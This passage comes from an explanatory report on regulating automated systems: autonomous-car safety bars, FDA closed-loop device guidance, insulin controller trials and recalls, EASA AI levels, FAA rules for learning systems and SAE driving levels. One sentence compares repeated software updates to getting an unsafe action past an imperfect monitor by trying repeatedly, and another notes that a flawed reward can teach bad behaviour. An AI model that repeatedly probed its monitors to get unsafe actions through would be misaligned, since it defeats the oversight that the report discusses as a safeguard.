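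Some faults also depend on how long a system has been running rather than how many people use it. A 32-bit millisecond counter overflows after 49.7 days, so any number of 30-day trials would miss the effects. At least some users need to have run the system for much longer than the others.

Before each stage, the manufacturer should decide which results would end it. One dangerous dose raises the upper bound on the rate of such doses from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. The manufacturer might be justified in extending the trial if a known sensor fault caused the dose, but should end it if nobody can explain the cause. After a software update, engineers can replay the recorded meals through the new version in an afternoon, then repeat the live stages with fewer people.

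### How safe is safe enough?

Even perfect evidence doesn't determine which failure rate to accept. For cars, the lowest standard in serious use is the average human driver. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, an organisation of state safety officials, complained that people have expected autonomous cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" human drivers' record (GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often Than* (2026)). On this view, any car that is safer than the average driver saves lives.

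Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the average driver "way too low" a bar. Teoh and colleagues note that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it reflects how people actually drive rather than how well they could. They consider it legitimate to compare a system with either standard, and add that beating human drivers doesn't by itself make a system "safe". A careful, sober driver who switches to a car that is only as safe as the average takes on more risk.

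Others want a machine to be far safer than any person. A software fault can be present in every car at once, and passengers can't protect themselves by paying more attention. A higher bar also takes more evidence. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing all of those, and leaving the mileage unchanged, gives a rough rate for sober drivers:

| Bar | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
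|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Sober driver | 0.64 | 470 million |
| Ten times safer than average | 0.109 | 2.75 billion |

Waiting for that evidence can lead to avoidable deaths. Kalra and Paddock describe how wrongly concluding that an autonomous car is not safer than human drivers leaves people exposed to those drivers for longer than necessary. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts American driving at about 3.2 trillion miles a year, with 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022. If autonomous cars drove 1% of those miles, a death rate half as high would save about 215 lives a year, and one 50% higher would cause about 215 more deaths.

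The number of lives lost to a delay today depends on how much driving it postpones. Waymo's fleet drives about 200 million miles a year, a distance over which human drivers would kill two or three people, so holding the fleet at that size for a year would directly lose few lives. But if the pause also postpones a fleet that would eventually drive half of all American miles, the loss could exceed 10,000 lives. Deploying too early can also cause delay. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes, one involving Uber and one involving Cruise, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes.

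The required standard also depends on what the machine replaces. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk where human surgeons often fail. The same is true of an insulin pump that compensates when a user forgets to dose for a meal. Moderate dependability would not be enough for an airliner's flight controls, because existing ones almost never fail.

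It makes sense to set a higher safety standard for self-driving cars as the fleet grows. A trial of a hundred cars can do little harm in total, so good evidence that they are no worse than average drivers could justify it. In a fleet of ten million, one shared fault could kill many people before anyone stopped it, so the developers should have to show that the cars are safer than careful drivers and that cyclists and pedestrians benefit as well as passengers. Otherwise a company could halve total deaths while doubling deaths among cyclists, who did not agree to take on that extra risk.

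## How do medical regulators limit devices that treat a patient automatically?

Regulators have to decide about medical devices before anyone has enough evidence to measure their rarest failures, so they examine a device's design as well as its results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained what it looks for in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). The guidance covers devices that measure something about a patient's body and use the measurement to adjust treatment automatically, such as these:

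| Device | What it measures | What it adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia machine | Exhaled anaesthetic, or brain activity (EEG) | Anaesthetic gas or drug infusion |
| Ventilator | Blood oxygen or exhaled carbon dioxide | Oxygen concentration and air pressure |
| Blood-pressure system | Blood pressure | Fluids and drugs that act on blood vessels |
| Insulin system | Glucose | Insulin |
| Temperature system | Body temperature | Heating or cooling |

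The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law. It relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing such controllers. Manufacturers following the standard specify how the device should respond, then test whether it does. For example, a doctor might raise the target of a blood-pressure controller from 65 to 75. If the pressure peaks at 78, the overshoot is 30% of the change. If it stays within 2 points of the target from the sixth minute on, the settling time is six minutes. If it comes to rest at 74, the lasting error is 1 point. The manufacturer should show that the device meets its specifications even when patients respond unusually strongly or weakly, receive other drugs or have a noisy sensor.

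### Starting, stopping and falling back

Before a device takes control, it needs enough information about the patient. The FDA calls these requirements entrance criteria. An anaesthesia system, for example, might require the patient's weight and a clean EEG signal. The FDA defines exit criteria as the information the device gives the user when automatic mode ends.

If the device detects a fault, it enters a fallback mode. For example, if the sensor of an automatic drug pump comes loose, the pump could sound an alarm and continue at a fixed rate. The screen should show how much drug the patient has received, the recent vital signs and the reason for the switch. When automatic mode resumes, the device should prompt staff to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise, if a nurse injected a dose by hand, the pump could exceed its limit on the total dose.

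The FDA recommends that manufacturers design a device's fallback around how long users need to react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they have had. It doesn't set a minimum time for people to respond.

It also suggests limits on the treatment itself: a highest and lowest rate, a maximum total over time, and limits on overshoot and on how quickly the rate can change. For example, a machine that controls both oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, about the concentration in ordinary air. The total should include any drug the patient has received that hasn't yet taken effect.

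### When good control hides a problem

A controller can hide a patient's decline by compensating for it. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally, and the controller keeps their blood pressure at 70 by tripling the dose of a drug. The pressure alarm stays silent because the pressure is normal. Without the controller, a nurse would have noticed the falling pressure or the need to keep raising the dose. The FDA therefore recommends that devices display current and past doses and warn users when delivery stays at its maximum for longer than expected.

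The guidance names four hazards that automation creates for users. Two are the automation bias and complacency that psychologists found in simulators. The others are loss of situational awareness, when people no longer know the state of the patient or device, and skill degradation, when they forget how to make decisions the machine normally makes.

If a device's instructions rely on the user to notice danger and intervene, the FDA wants test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. The FDA also suggests letting trainees experience complacency and failed alarms in practice sessions, which can encourage them to think critically when they use automated systems and so make fewer errors.

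### The limits on one insulin system

In December 2019, the FDA authorised Tandem's Control-IQ as the first of a new category of insulin controllers that work with separately authorised pumps and sensors. The category has binding requirements, unlike the later guidance. Control-IQ forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead and acts within these limits:

| Situation | What Control-IQ does |
|---|---|
| Forecast of 112.5 to 160 mg/dL | Leaves the background rate as programmed |
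| Forecast below 112.5 | Reduces background insulin, and stops it if the forecast falls below 70 |
| Forecast above 160 | Increases background insulin |
| Forecast above 180 | Can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour and at most 6 units |
| No sensor reading for 20 minutes | Returns to the programmed rate, but no more than 3 units an hour |

Each correction is 60% of the dose that would bring predicted glucose down to 110 mg/dL. Users can't change that target, but they can change their background insulin rates, the amount of insulin they take for a given amount of carbohydrate, and the setting for how far one unit of insulin lowers their glucose. They can also turn on a sleep mode, which aims for a narrower glucose range without correction doses, or an exercise mode, which aims for higher glucose.

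The six-unit cap protects some people much more than others. By the earlier rule of thumb, one unit lowers glucose by about 45 mg/dL in someone who uses 40 units a day, so even a forecast of 400 would call for a correction of only 3.9 units (0.6 × 290/45), which is below the cap. In someone who uses 100 units a day, one unit lowers glucose by about 18 mg/dL, and the cap would reduce the correction at the same forecast from 9.7 units to 6. For a child who uses 10 units a day, 6 units is more than half a day's insulin. If a parent entered 18 instead of 180 as the effect of one unit, a forecast of 290 would call for 6 units instead of 0.6, and the cap would allow it. Other checks, based on the child's total daily insulin, would have to catch the mistake.

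### What the trials found

*Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* (Haidar, Legault and colleagues, 2021) reports an early trial of predictive control. In the trial, 36 adults used an automatic system for 12 days and an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor for another 12, in random order. The researchers made the controller less aggressive than earlier versions as a precaution, because nobody would be monitoring the participants remotely.

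Median time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 69%, and time below 70 fell from 3.5% to 1.6%. Most of the increase in time in range came at night. The system ran automatically 90.2% of the time, so participants spent more than two hours a day in the fallback mode, without automatic control. That is often enough that designers need to give the fallback mode as much attention as the main controller.

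The system adjusted only the background rate and gave no automatic correction doses. But as Haidar and colleagues point out, a rate of 6 units an hour for 10 minutes delivers one unit, just as a correction dose would. A ban on automatic correction doses therefore restricts very little unless the rate is also limited.

*Continuous glucose monitoring, automated insulin delivery, and remote care in adolescents*, a review, describes a larger trial of Control-IQ, in which 112 of 168 participants used the system for six months and their time in range rose from 61% to 71%. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a 2025 analysis of 65 randomised trials, which found an average gain of about 12 percentage points across automated systems. This is good evidence that these systems improve everyday control when users announce their meals.

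The evidence is thinner for systems that don't need meal announcements. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Pryor et al., 2025) reports a trial of a small neural network called AIDANET in six adults. Each spent a week with AIDANET and a week with their usual treatment, in random order. Average time in range was 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual treatment, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% with AIDANET and 0.9% with usual treatment, but six people are too few to conclude much from either difference.

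Participants also counted carbohydrates on one day and announced meals in a simpler way on another. Their glucose was in range 57.1% of the time with carbohydrate counting and 70.5% with the simpler method. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a little user input may improve performance. But one day of each method per person can't show this, since one large dinner could change the result.

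A 2026 study tested MiniMed's Vivera algorithm on 24 adults over three consecutive three-week phases, as Isaacs reports:

| Phase | Time in range |
|---|---|
| Users announced every meal | 82.3% |
| Users announced no meals | 73.8% |
| Users announced meals when they wanted to | 76.7% |

Participants spent about two fewer hours a day in their target glucose range when they stopped announcing meals. Time below 54 mg/dL, a dangerous low, stayed between 0.2% and 0.3% in every phase, so the reduction in time in range probably came mostly from high glucose after meals. Before the study, participants had well-controlled diabetes and spent about 83% of their time in range on the 780G. People who struggle to control their glucose might lose more time in range if they stopped announcing meals, or might gain some because they already forget many announcements.

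### What small trials miss

Severe hypoglycaemia, a blood sugar low that requires another person's help, is rare in these trials. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* tested two older MiniMed systems and reported 1.82 severe lows per 100 patient-years of automatic treatment. The no-announcement phase of the Vivera study covered about 1.4 patient-years. At the older systems' rate, there would be a 97% chance of no severe lows in a study of that size. If the rate for Vivera without announcements were ten times as high, the chance would still be 78%.

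The 3/*n* rule gives the highest rate that each study could leave plausible if nobody had a severe low:

| Study | Automatic treatment, patient-years | Highest plausible rate per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| AIDANET | 0.12 | 2,600 |
| Haidar and colleagues | 1.2 | 250 |
| Vivera without announcements | 1.4 | 220 |
| Control-IQ | 56 | 5.4 |

A manufacturer would need about 165 patient-years without a severe low, or 330 people treated for six months, to show that a new system's rate is no worse than 1.82 per 100 patient-years. That benchmark is also uncertain because it is based on about one event in a trial with 129 people on automatic treatment for six months.

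Close supervision can also make a system look safer than it is. Haidar and colleagues note that staff who monitor participants remotely may intervene before low blood sugar becomes serious. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)*, participants first spent about 36 hours in a hotel, and staff monitored them remotely after they went home. Such precautions are sensible in a first test, but the results then reflect the controller and its supervisors together.

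### Recalls

Several recalls of automated insulin systems involved parts other than the dosing algorithm. In 2024, Tandem corrected an iPhone app used with its pumps, including those running Control-IQ. The app kept crashing and restarting, and the constant Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery. By mid-April that year, Tandem had received 224 reports of injuries and no reports of deaths. Once the battery was flat, the pump couldn't deliver insulin even in its fallback mode.

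In 2023, Insulet corrected the Omnipod 5's Android app, which could ignore a decimal point if the user typed it first. Someone who typed ".5" could get 5 units instead of 0.5. In an earlier recall, Medtronic replaced pumps, including its first hybrid closed-loop model, because a broken plastic ring could leave the insulin cartridge loose and cause the pump to deliver too much or too little insulin. Medtronic had received reports of 2,175 injuries and one death.

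Glucose sensors can also fail. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave false low readings over long periods, and said the fault may be linked to 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide. Many people use these sensors without an automatic pump, so the figures don't measure the risk of closed-loop systems. But a controller that receives false low readings will withhold insulin, possibly all night while the person is asleep.

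These reports don't prove that the device caused each injury, and they leave out cases that nobody reports. Faults that are easy to recognise are also more likely to be reported. A flat battery or a tenfold dose has an obvious cause, but if a controller gave slightly too much insulin after exercise, the resulting low blood sugar would look like an ordinary part of diabetes. The small number of recalls over dosing algorithms is therefore weak evidence that the algorithms have no faults.

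### The consensus on fully closed loops

In October 2026, researchers led by Brynn Marks of the charity Breakthrough T1D published the consensus that rules out requiring users to announce meals and exercise. In HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026), Marks explains that people using today's systems have to announce even sleep, and accepts that some may still want to dose for meals.

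The consensus leaves the technology open. A system could use a neural network, a second hormone, extra sensors or an additional drug, provided it meets the same standards. As Isaacs describes them, these include spending less than 1% of the time below 54 mg/dL and enough time in a tighter range of 70 to 140:

| Class | Time between 70 and 140 | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 50% | More than 12 |
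| 2 | More than 70% | More than 16.8 |
| 1 | More than 90% | More than 21.6 |

Class 1a adds a 30-minute exercise test in which glucose must never fall below 54. Trials must also enrol representative patients and measure distress and quality of life. People who start with poor scores must improve, and those who start with good scores must not get worse. These rules stop a company from qualifying a device by testing it only on highly motivated volunteers on low-carbohydrate diets.

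By these standards, Vivera without announcements is probably near the bottom class. Isaacs reports that 50% of time in the tighter range corresponds to roughly 70% in the usual one. Vivera reached 73.8% in the usual range, with few dangerous lows. But the study didn't have representative participants or test how burdensome each way of announcing meals was.

Standards for results are a sensible way to compare very different designs, but these are weaker on rare harm. The 1% limit permits an average of 14 minutes a day below 54 mg/dL, and a system could meet it while occasionally causing a very long episode of low glucose. The exercise test is also fairly easy. Participants start in the tighter range and have eaten no carbohydrate for two hours, so they have little insulin still working. Someone who runs half an hour after lunch is at greater risk. A regulator would still need limits on individual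 doses and evidence about faults, because a system can have a good average without either.

### When a clinician is in the room

Anaesthesia can go wrong faster than insulin treatment, but a trained person is already present. For example, an electric scalpel can drown out the EEG signal that an anaesthesia controller uses. The patient may then wake during surgery if the drug stops for too long, or their blood pressure and breathing may fail if it continues at too high a rate. An anaesthetist can check the patient's pulse, blood pressure and movement and set the dose by hand. An insulin pump at home has to fall back on a setting that is reasonably safe while its user sleeps.

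Designers can also let a device reduce a treatment by itself but not increase it. Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys, which the FDA approved in 2013, sedated healthy adults with propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations. It could reduce or stop the drug if a patient's oxygen fell or the patient stopped responding to prompts, but only a clinician could increase the dose. In a trial of 1,000 patients, those on Sedasys lost less oxygen than those given the usual sedatives. Sedasys sold poorly, and the company withdrew it in 2016.

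One-way authority suits sedation for a short examination because too little sedative is usually just unpleasant, while too much can stop a patient's breathing. It would suit insulin less well because withholding insulin for many hours is also dangerous.

In automatic ventilation, the sensor may matter more than the control formula. The FDA gives the example of a device that adjusts oxygen for newborns. It is meant to control the oxygen in the baby's arteries, but staff can't draw blood continuously, so the device uses a light sensor on the skin. Such sensors can be less accurate when oxygen is low, which is when a correct reading matters most. A sensor may be accurate enough for a nurse, who also sees the baby's colour and breathing, but not for a controller that has no other information.

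A clinician's presence doesn't guarantee an independent check. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a hospital trial in which a learned system recommended insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes and doctors decided whether to use them. The doctors accepted 98.9% of the recommendations. These patients' glucose was in range 76.4% of the time, compared with 73.6% when senior specialists chose the doses unaided. The results suggest that the recommendations were generally good, but they don't show whether the doctors would have caught a bad one.

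Some hospital systems already dose insulin without anyone entering meals. *The use of technology in type 2 diabetes and prediabetes* describes a randomised trial of 136 people with type 2 diabetes, in which a fully closed loop increased the share of time glucose stayed in the target range by 24 percentage points over injections, with no increase in low blood sugar. Most people with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin, so this result can't be assumed to hold for type 1.

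### Machine learning and approved changes

The 2023 guidance is much less specific about machine learning. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training, and to explain how the patients in the data represent the people who will use the device. But the FDA says the guidance isn't intended to give recommendations specific to machine learning, and advises companies to discuss such designs with the agency individually before applying.

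Case-by-case discussion helps because learned controllers differ in what regulators can check. AIDANET's network copies an existing predictive controller but needs only 11 kilobytes of storage instead of about 3,500. In a comparison, 99% of the network's small doses differed from the original's by less than 0.032 units, and there were no differences when glucose was below 70. At one dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% is about three doses a day, so a regulator should also ask how large the biggest difference was.

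A dosing rule learned from reward can't be compared in this way, because there is no original to copy. Syfrah lists a registered University of Virginia trial that adds a meal-dosing component trained by reinforcement learning to AIDANET. When the FDA discusses a design like this in private, competitors, doctors and patients may not learn what evidence it required.

The FDA has since given more detailed advice on updating learned systems. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without applying again each time. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should contain:

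- the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects

An insulin company might plan to retrain its meal detector twice a year on new data. The plan could require each version to pass the same tests on patients whose data was not used in training, and to lead to dangerous doses no more often than the previous version. The inputs, the group of patients allowed to use the device, and the limit of 2 units of insulin per meal would stay fixed. Raising the limit to 7 units would fall outside the plan and could require a new application, because it would give the controller more authority.

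A company that keeps trying new versions may eventually get a bad one through the tests by luck, just as repeated proposals can get an unsafe action past an imperfect monitor. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data. It should also specify how the company will detect a bad update after release and return to the previous version.

These plans are now an established route. The FDA published draft guidance on them in 2023 and a final version in 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, and issued the current version in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) explains that the guidance also describes when a change still needs a new application. An international forum of medical regulators has published its own guidance to bring countries' rules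 for software closer together, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

The FDA still has to decide how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a discussion paper about these devices (FDA, 2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the paper's basic approach of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error's consequences would be. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

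The two measures would help distinguish a chatbot that explains a prescription from one that orders the drug. But like Sheridan and Verplank's levels, they are too coarse to set limits on a device that delivers the drug, because they don't account for how much the device could deliver in response to a single false reading.

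## How do regulators decide what aircraft and cars may do without a pilot or driver?

Regulators of aircraft and cars also sort machines into levels, mostly by who is supposed to be in charge. They need a separate description of where, when and under what conditions the machine may operate. Driverless cars already carry passengers on public roads, while Europe's aviation regulator is still writing its first general rules for AI that assists people.

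### EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides which aircraft and equipment may fly in Europe. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI, numbered 0 to 3. The agency's latest draft divides three of them further, according to a blog summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026):

| Level | What the AI does | Who holds authority | Example |
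|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | People, and the AI has no link to their decisions | A program that sorts sensor records |
| 1A | Improves what a person perceives | The person | A clearer weather radar picture |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | The person | Route suggestions |
| 2A | Acts to help a person reach their goal | The person, who can override it at any time | Autopilot adjustments under supervision |
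| 2B | Shares a goal and tasks with a person | Mostly the person | Handling several air traffic control tasks under supervision |
| 3A | Decides and acts | The AI, with a remote person who steps in when alerted | A cargo drone with a supervisor on the ground |
| 3B | Decides and acts | The AI alone | The same drone with no supervisor |

The examples for levels 1 and 2 come from 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a drone blog.

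A small change in design can move a system up a level. Suppose software listens to air traffic control and identifies the next radio frequency the crew needs. If it displays the frequency and the pilot tunes the radio, the system is level 1B. If it tunes the radio itself and the pilot can change the frequency back, the system is level 2A.

The levels apply only to AI, which EASA defines as software that infers its outputs from data or a knowledge base. A conventional program has no level, however much authority it has. MCAS, which crashed two airliners, was a conventional program, so a system with a low AI level, or none, can still do serious harm.

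### What the 2025 proposal would require

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of detailed specifications for AI at levels 1 and 2. Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that warns pilots when a vehicle is on the runway. (Runway incursion detection is among the uses that Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists for aircraft.) Going by the descriptions in 120magl and in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article that quotes the agency at length, the company would have to:

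1. Define the conditions in which the system will work, such as types of runway, light and weather.
2. Show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and keep the two sets of data independent.
3. Assess the risks before applying, including hazards specific to AI, such as a confident answer to an image unlike any in the training data.
4. Meet an assurance level based on how severe and how likely the harm is.
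5. Give pilots enough explanation to understand the system's limits and intervene.
6. Measure performance in service, detect deviations and keep records.

The first two steps are harder than they look. In its existing guidance, EASA asks for evidence that there are no safety gaps anywhere in the approved conditions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) suggests dividing those conditions into boxes and checking how much data each contains. If a company describes a runway scene with three quantities and splits each into ten ranges, it has 1,000 boxes to fill. With ten quantities, it has 10 billion. Many of those boxes will represent physically impossible conditions, such as heavy snow at 35 °C, but someone has to justify leaving them out.

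The proposal also restricts which systems are eligible. In Halldale's article, EASA explains that it is initially limiting how critical an AI system may be and prohibiting safety-related systems from learning in service. 120magl lists the exclusions as systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that learn during operation, high-impact hybrids of different AI techniques, and AI verification tools that no person independently checks. The proposal would therefore exclude an AI that flew an airliner by itself, both because of its level and because its failure could be catastrophic.

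The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants to go further. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Taken literally, that would rule out level 2 for such work. The association's objection to systems that nobody can inspect is stronger than its objection to machine authority in general, because pilots already let conventional autopilots act under supervision and must follow a collision-avoidance system's instructions when they conflict with a human controller's.

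Comments on the proposal closed on 10 March 2026, according to EASA's consultation system. The agency had still not adopted it by 10 September, when Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal was awaiting the agency's responses to comments. A second proposal will then connect the general requirements to the rules for particular parts of aviation. Until then, EASA can use special conditions, which are requirements for an individual project. It already applies its guidance in this way, according to its second AI roadmap.

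### Level 3 and reinforcement learning

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI and invited comments until 12 August. A concept paper isn't binding, but it sets out objectives that the agency may later turn into rules. This issue adds level 3, where the user may be far away or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored facts and rules.

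Reinforcement learning doesn't fit easily into the earlier guidance, which relies on checking the training data. An engineer can check a set of runway photographs for gaps, but a system trained by reinforcement creates its own data by acting, usually in a simulator. The engineer therefore has to check whether the simulated situations were broad and realistic enough, and whether the reward favoured the right behaviour. According to mefby, the draft extends the idea of representative data to training scenarios. This addresses the quality of the scenarios better than the choice of reward, since a flawed reward can teach bad behaviour even in realistic scenarios.

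For level 3, the draft proposes two alternatives to continuous monitoring by a pilot. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate automatic system does the monitoring. According to mefby, EASA intends both to satisfy the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight.

Remote oversight relies on a supervisor who takes over only when an alarm sounds, which is the kind Bainbridge warned about. Delegated oversight may be safer, but it is hard to call it human oversight. It resembles the runtime monitors described earlier and should have to meet the same conditions: its own measurements, a way to block commands, and a backup that keeps the aircraft safe. A second neural network trained to imitate a careful supervisor would not meet these conditions just because it is separate from the system it oversees.

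The draft also proposes letting a developer qualify for an assurance level one step lower if its AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never where failure could be catastrophic. This could help a useful warning system reach aircraft sooner. But the evidence of a safety benefit will mostly concern common events, while the assurance work is largely meant to find rare faults.

Pilotless airliners still appear to be a long way off. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, and expects to approve 3B systems in 2050.

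### Learned and learning systems

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes a learned system, which engineers train and then freeze before use, from a learning system, which keeps changing during use. The training method does not affect the classification, so a controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator is a learned system if its developers freeze it before installing it.

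The FAA can keep much of its existing approach for learned systems. The company tests one version, the agency accepts it, and both monitor how it performs. If the company retrains the system on data from service, the new version goes through safety assurance again. This limits how often the company can update the system, but it also makes it possible to know which version was flying when something went wrong.

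If a system keeps learning, the FAA has no fixed version to approve. Suppose 500 aircraft carry a landing aid and each makes six landings a day. If the software is fixed, the fleet collects data on one version from 3,000 landings a day. If each copy adjusts itself after every landing, the fleet produces 3,000 versions a day, each with a record of only one landing.

Learning may also make a system worse. A copy that spends the winter at an airport with worn runway markings might learn to ignore markings. The FAA warns that systems can learn inaccurate lessons, or lessons that don't generalise, and so gradually lose the safety they started with. Pilots also need to know how the equipment behaves and how it fails, but two aircraft of the same type could behave differently on the same approach.

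To certify a system that keeps learning, a company would have to show that the learning process can't produce an unsafe version, which is a much larger claim than showing that one version is safe. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests that such systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

Small, bounded changes that a system makes to itself are easier for regulators to accept. The Omnipod 5 insulin pump adapts one number in a fixed formula, and engineers can test that formula over the number's whole range. They can't do the same for a network that can change 100,000 of its numbers. An aviation regulator could reasonably allow the first kind of adaptation long before the second.

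### The missing standard

Aviation has no agreed method for proving that a system is safe, even for learned systems. A joint group from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing one, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) still described it as forthcoming in August 2026, under the number AS6983. In the meantime, the FAA settles what evidence a company must provide through papers written for each project.

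Christensen and colleagues report that existing methods have worked for some applications, including one that recognises runway signs, up to level C, the middle of aviation's five design assurance levels. Ordinary verification isn't enough at the two stricter levels.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center studied one way around this for collision avoidance. Engineers can calculate in advance the best advice for every combination of positions and movements and store it in a table. The full table for a new collision-avoidance system takes hundreds of gigabytes, but the latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can reproduce most of the table in far less space, though it makes mistakes.

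A "safety net" corrects the network's errors. Engineers compare the network's answers with every entry in the table and save the entries it gets wrong. In flight, the software checks this short list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. A less accurate network is still safe but needs a longer list. If the table had a million entries and the network got 97% right, the list would have 30,000.

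This works because there is an original to check the network against, as there was for the AIDANET insulin network. A network that recognises runways in photographs has no table of every possible photograph. The guarantee also covers only the points in the table, not the values between them, and the check can't detect errors in the table's own advice. Christensen and colleagues tested simplified systems, and the full versions have up to 10,000 times as many combinations. For a function that fits these limits, though, engineers can check every point in the table instead of arguing about how the network generalises.

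### Levels of driving

SAE also publishes the best-known levels for cars, in its standard J3016:

| Level | Who drives | Who takes over if something fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person, perhaps with warnings or brief interventions | The person | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | The person, with help on steering or speed | The person | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed while the person watches the road | The person | Cruise control combined with lane centring |
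| 3 | The system, in certain conditions | The person, when the system asks | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in motorway traffic |
| 4 | The system, in certain conditions | The system | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | The system, anywhere a person could drive | The system | None in service |

The driver's role changes most between levels 2 and 3, because level 3 is the first at which they may stop watching the road. At level 4 the system has to deal with its own failures, which is the largest change in what the machine must do. A level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do, not how well it does it, so a level 4 system can still drive badly.

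SAE calls the "certain conditions" the operational design domain, which can specify roads, places, speeds, weather and times of day. Risk depends more on the domain than on the level. For example, a shuttle that follows one campus road at 10 mph and a lorry that crosses Texas at night can both be at level 4.

When a trip can't or shouldn't continue, a driverless vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the chance of a crash. Usually that means parking at the roadside. This is a modest goal, and aircraft in flight have no equivalent, which is one reason autonomy has advanced further on roads than in aviation.

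### At the edge of the approved conditions

Suppose a company may run a robotaxi in a mapped part of a city at up to 15 m/s (54 km/h), as long as its sensors can see at least 30 metres. The car needs exactly 30 metres to stop from that speed, given the half-second delay and braking of 5 m/s² from the earlier example.

Suppose fog forms while a driverless car is on a trip. The car is approved to drive only when its sensors can see at least 30 metres. They can see 60 metres now, but that range is shrinking by half a metre a second, so the car will leave its approved conditions in 60 seconds. The nearest safe place to stop is 750 metres ahead, which takes 50 seconds to reach. The car therefore has ten seconds to decide whether to head there, even though current conditions are well within the limit.

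If the car waits 20 seconds, the range will drop to 30 metres while it is still 150 metres from the stopping place. It can drive the rest of the way safely by slowing to 10 m/s, at which it needs only 15 metres to stop. But it will then be outside its operational design domain, so testers who examine it only within that domain would never see this manoeuvre. The fallback therefore has to work in somewhat worse conditions than the main system.

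The car also has to choose where to stop. A kerb is usually better than a traffic lane, and a lane is better than a railway crossing or a fire station's exit. The car may request help from remote staff. At Waymo, those staff answer the software's questions and suggest a path, but the software keeps control of the car.

That arrangement can fail when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. There were so many requests that staff answered late, and the waiting cars blocked traffic until the company suspended the service.

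Stopping to ask staff a question is sensible for one car, but a regulator also has to consider what happens when the whole fleet does it. If ten staff each take 30 seconds to answer a question, together they can answer 20 a minute. If 60 questions a minute arrive, 600 cars will be waiting after a quarter of an hour, and the next one will wait half an hour.

### Approval before use

Most countries outside North America require an authority to approve a type of vehicle before its manufacturer can sell it. United Nations Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, set the first shared rules for approving level 3 systems. It initially covered lane keeping at up to 60 km/h on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

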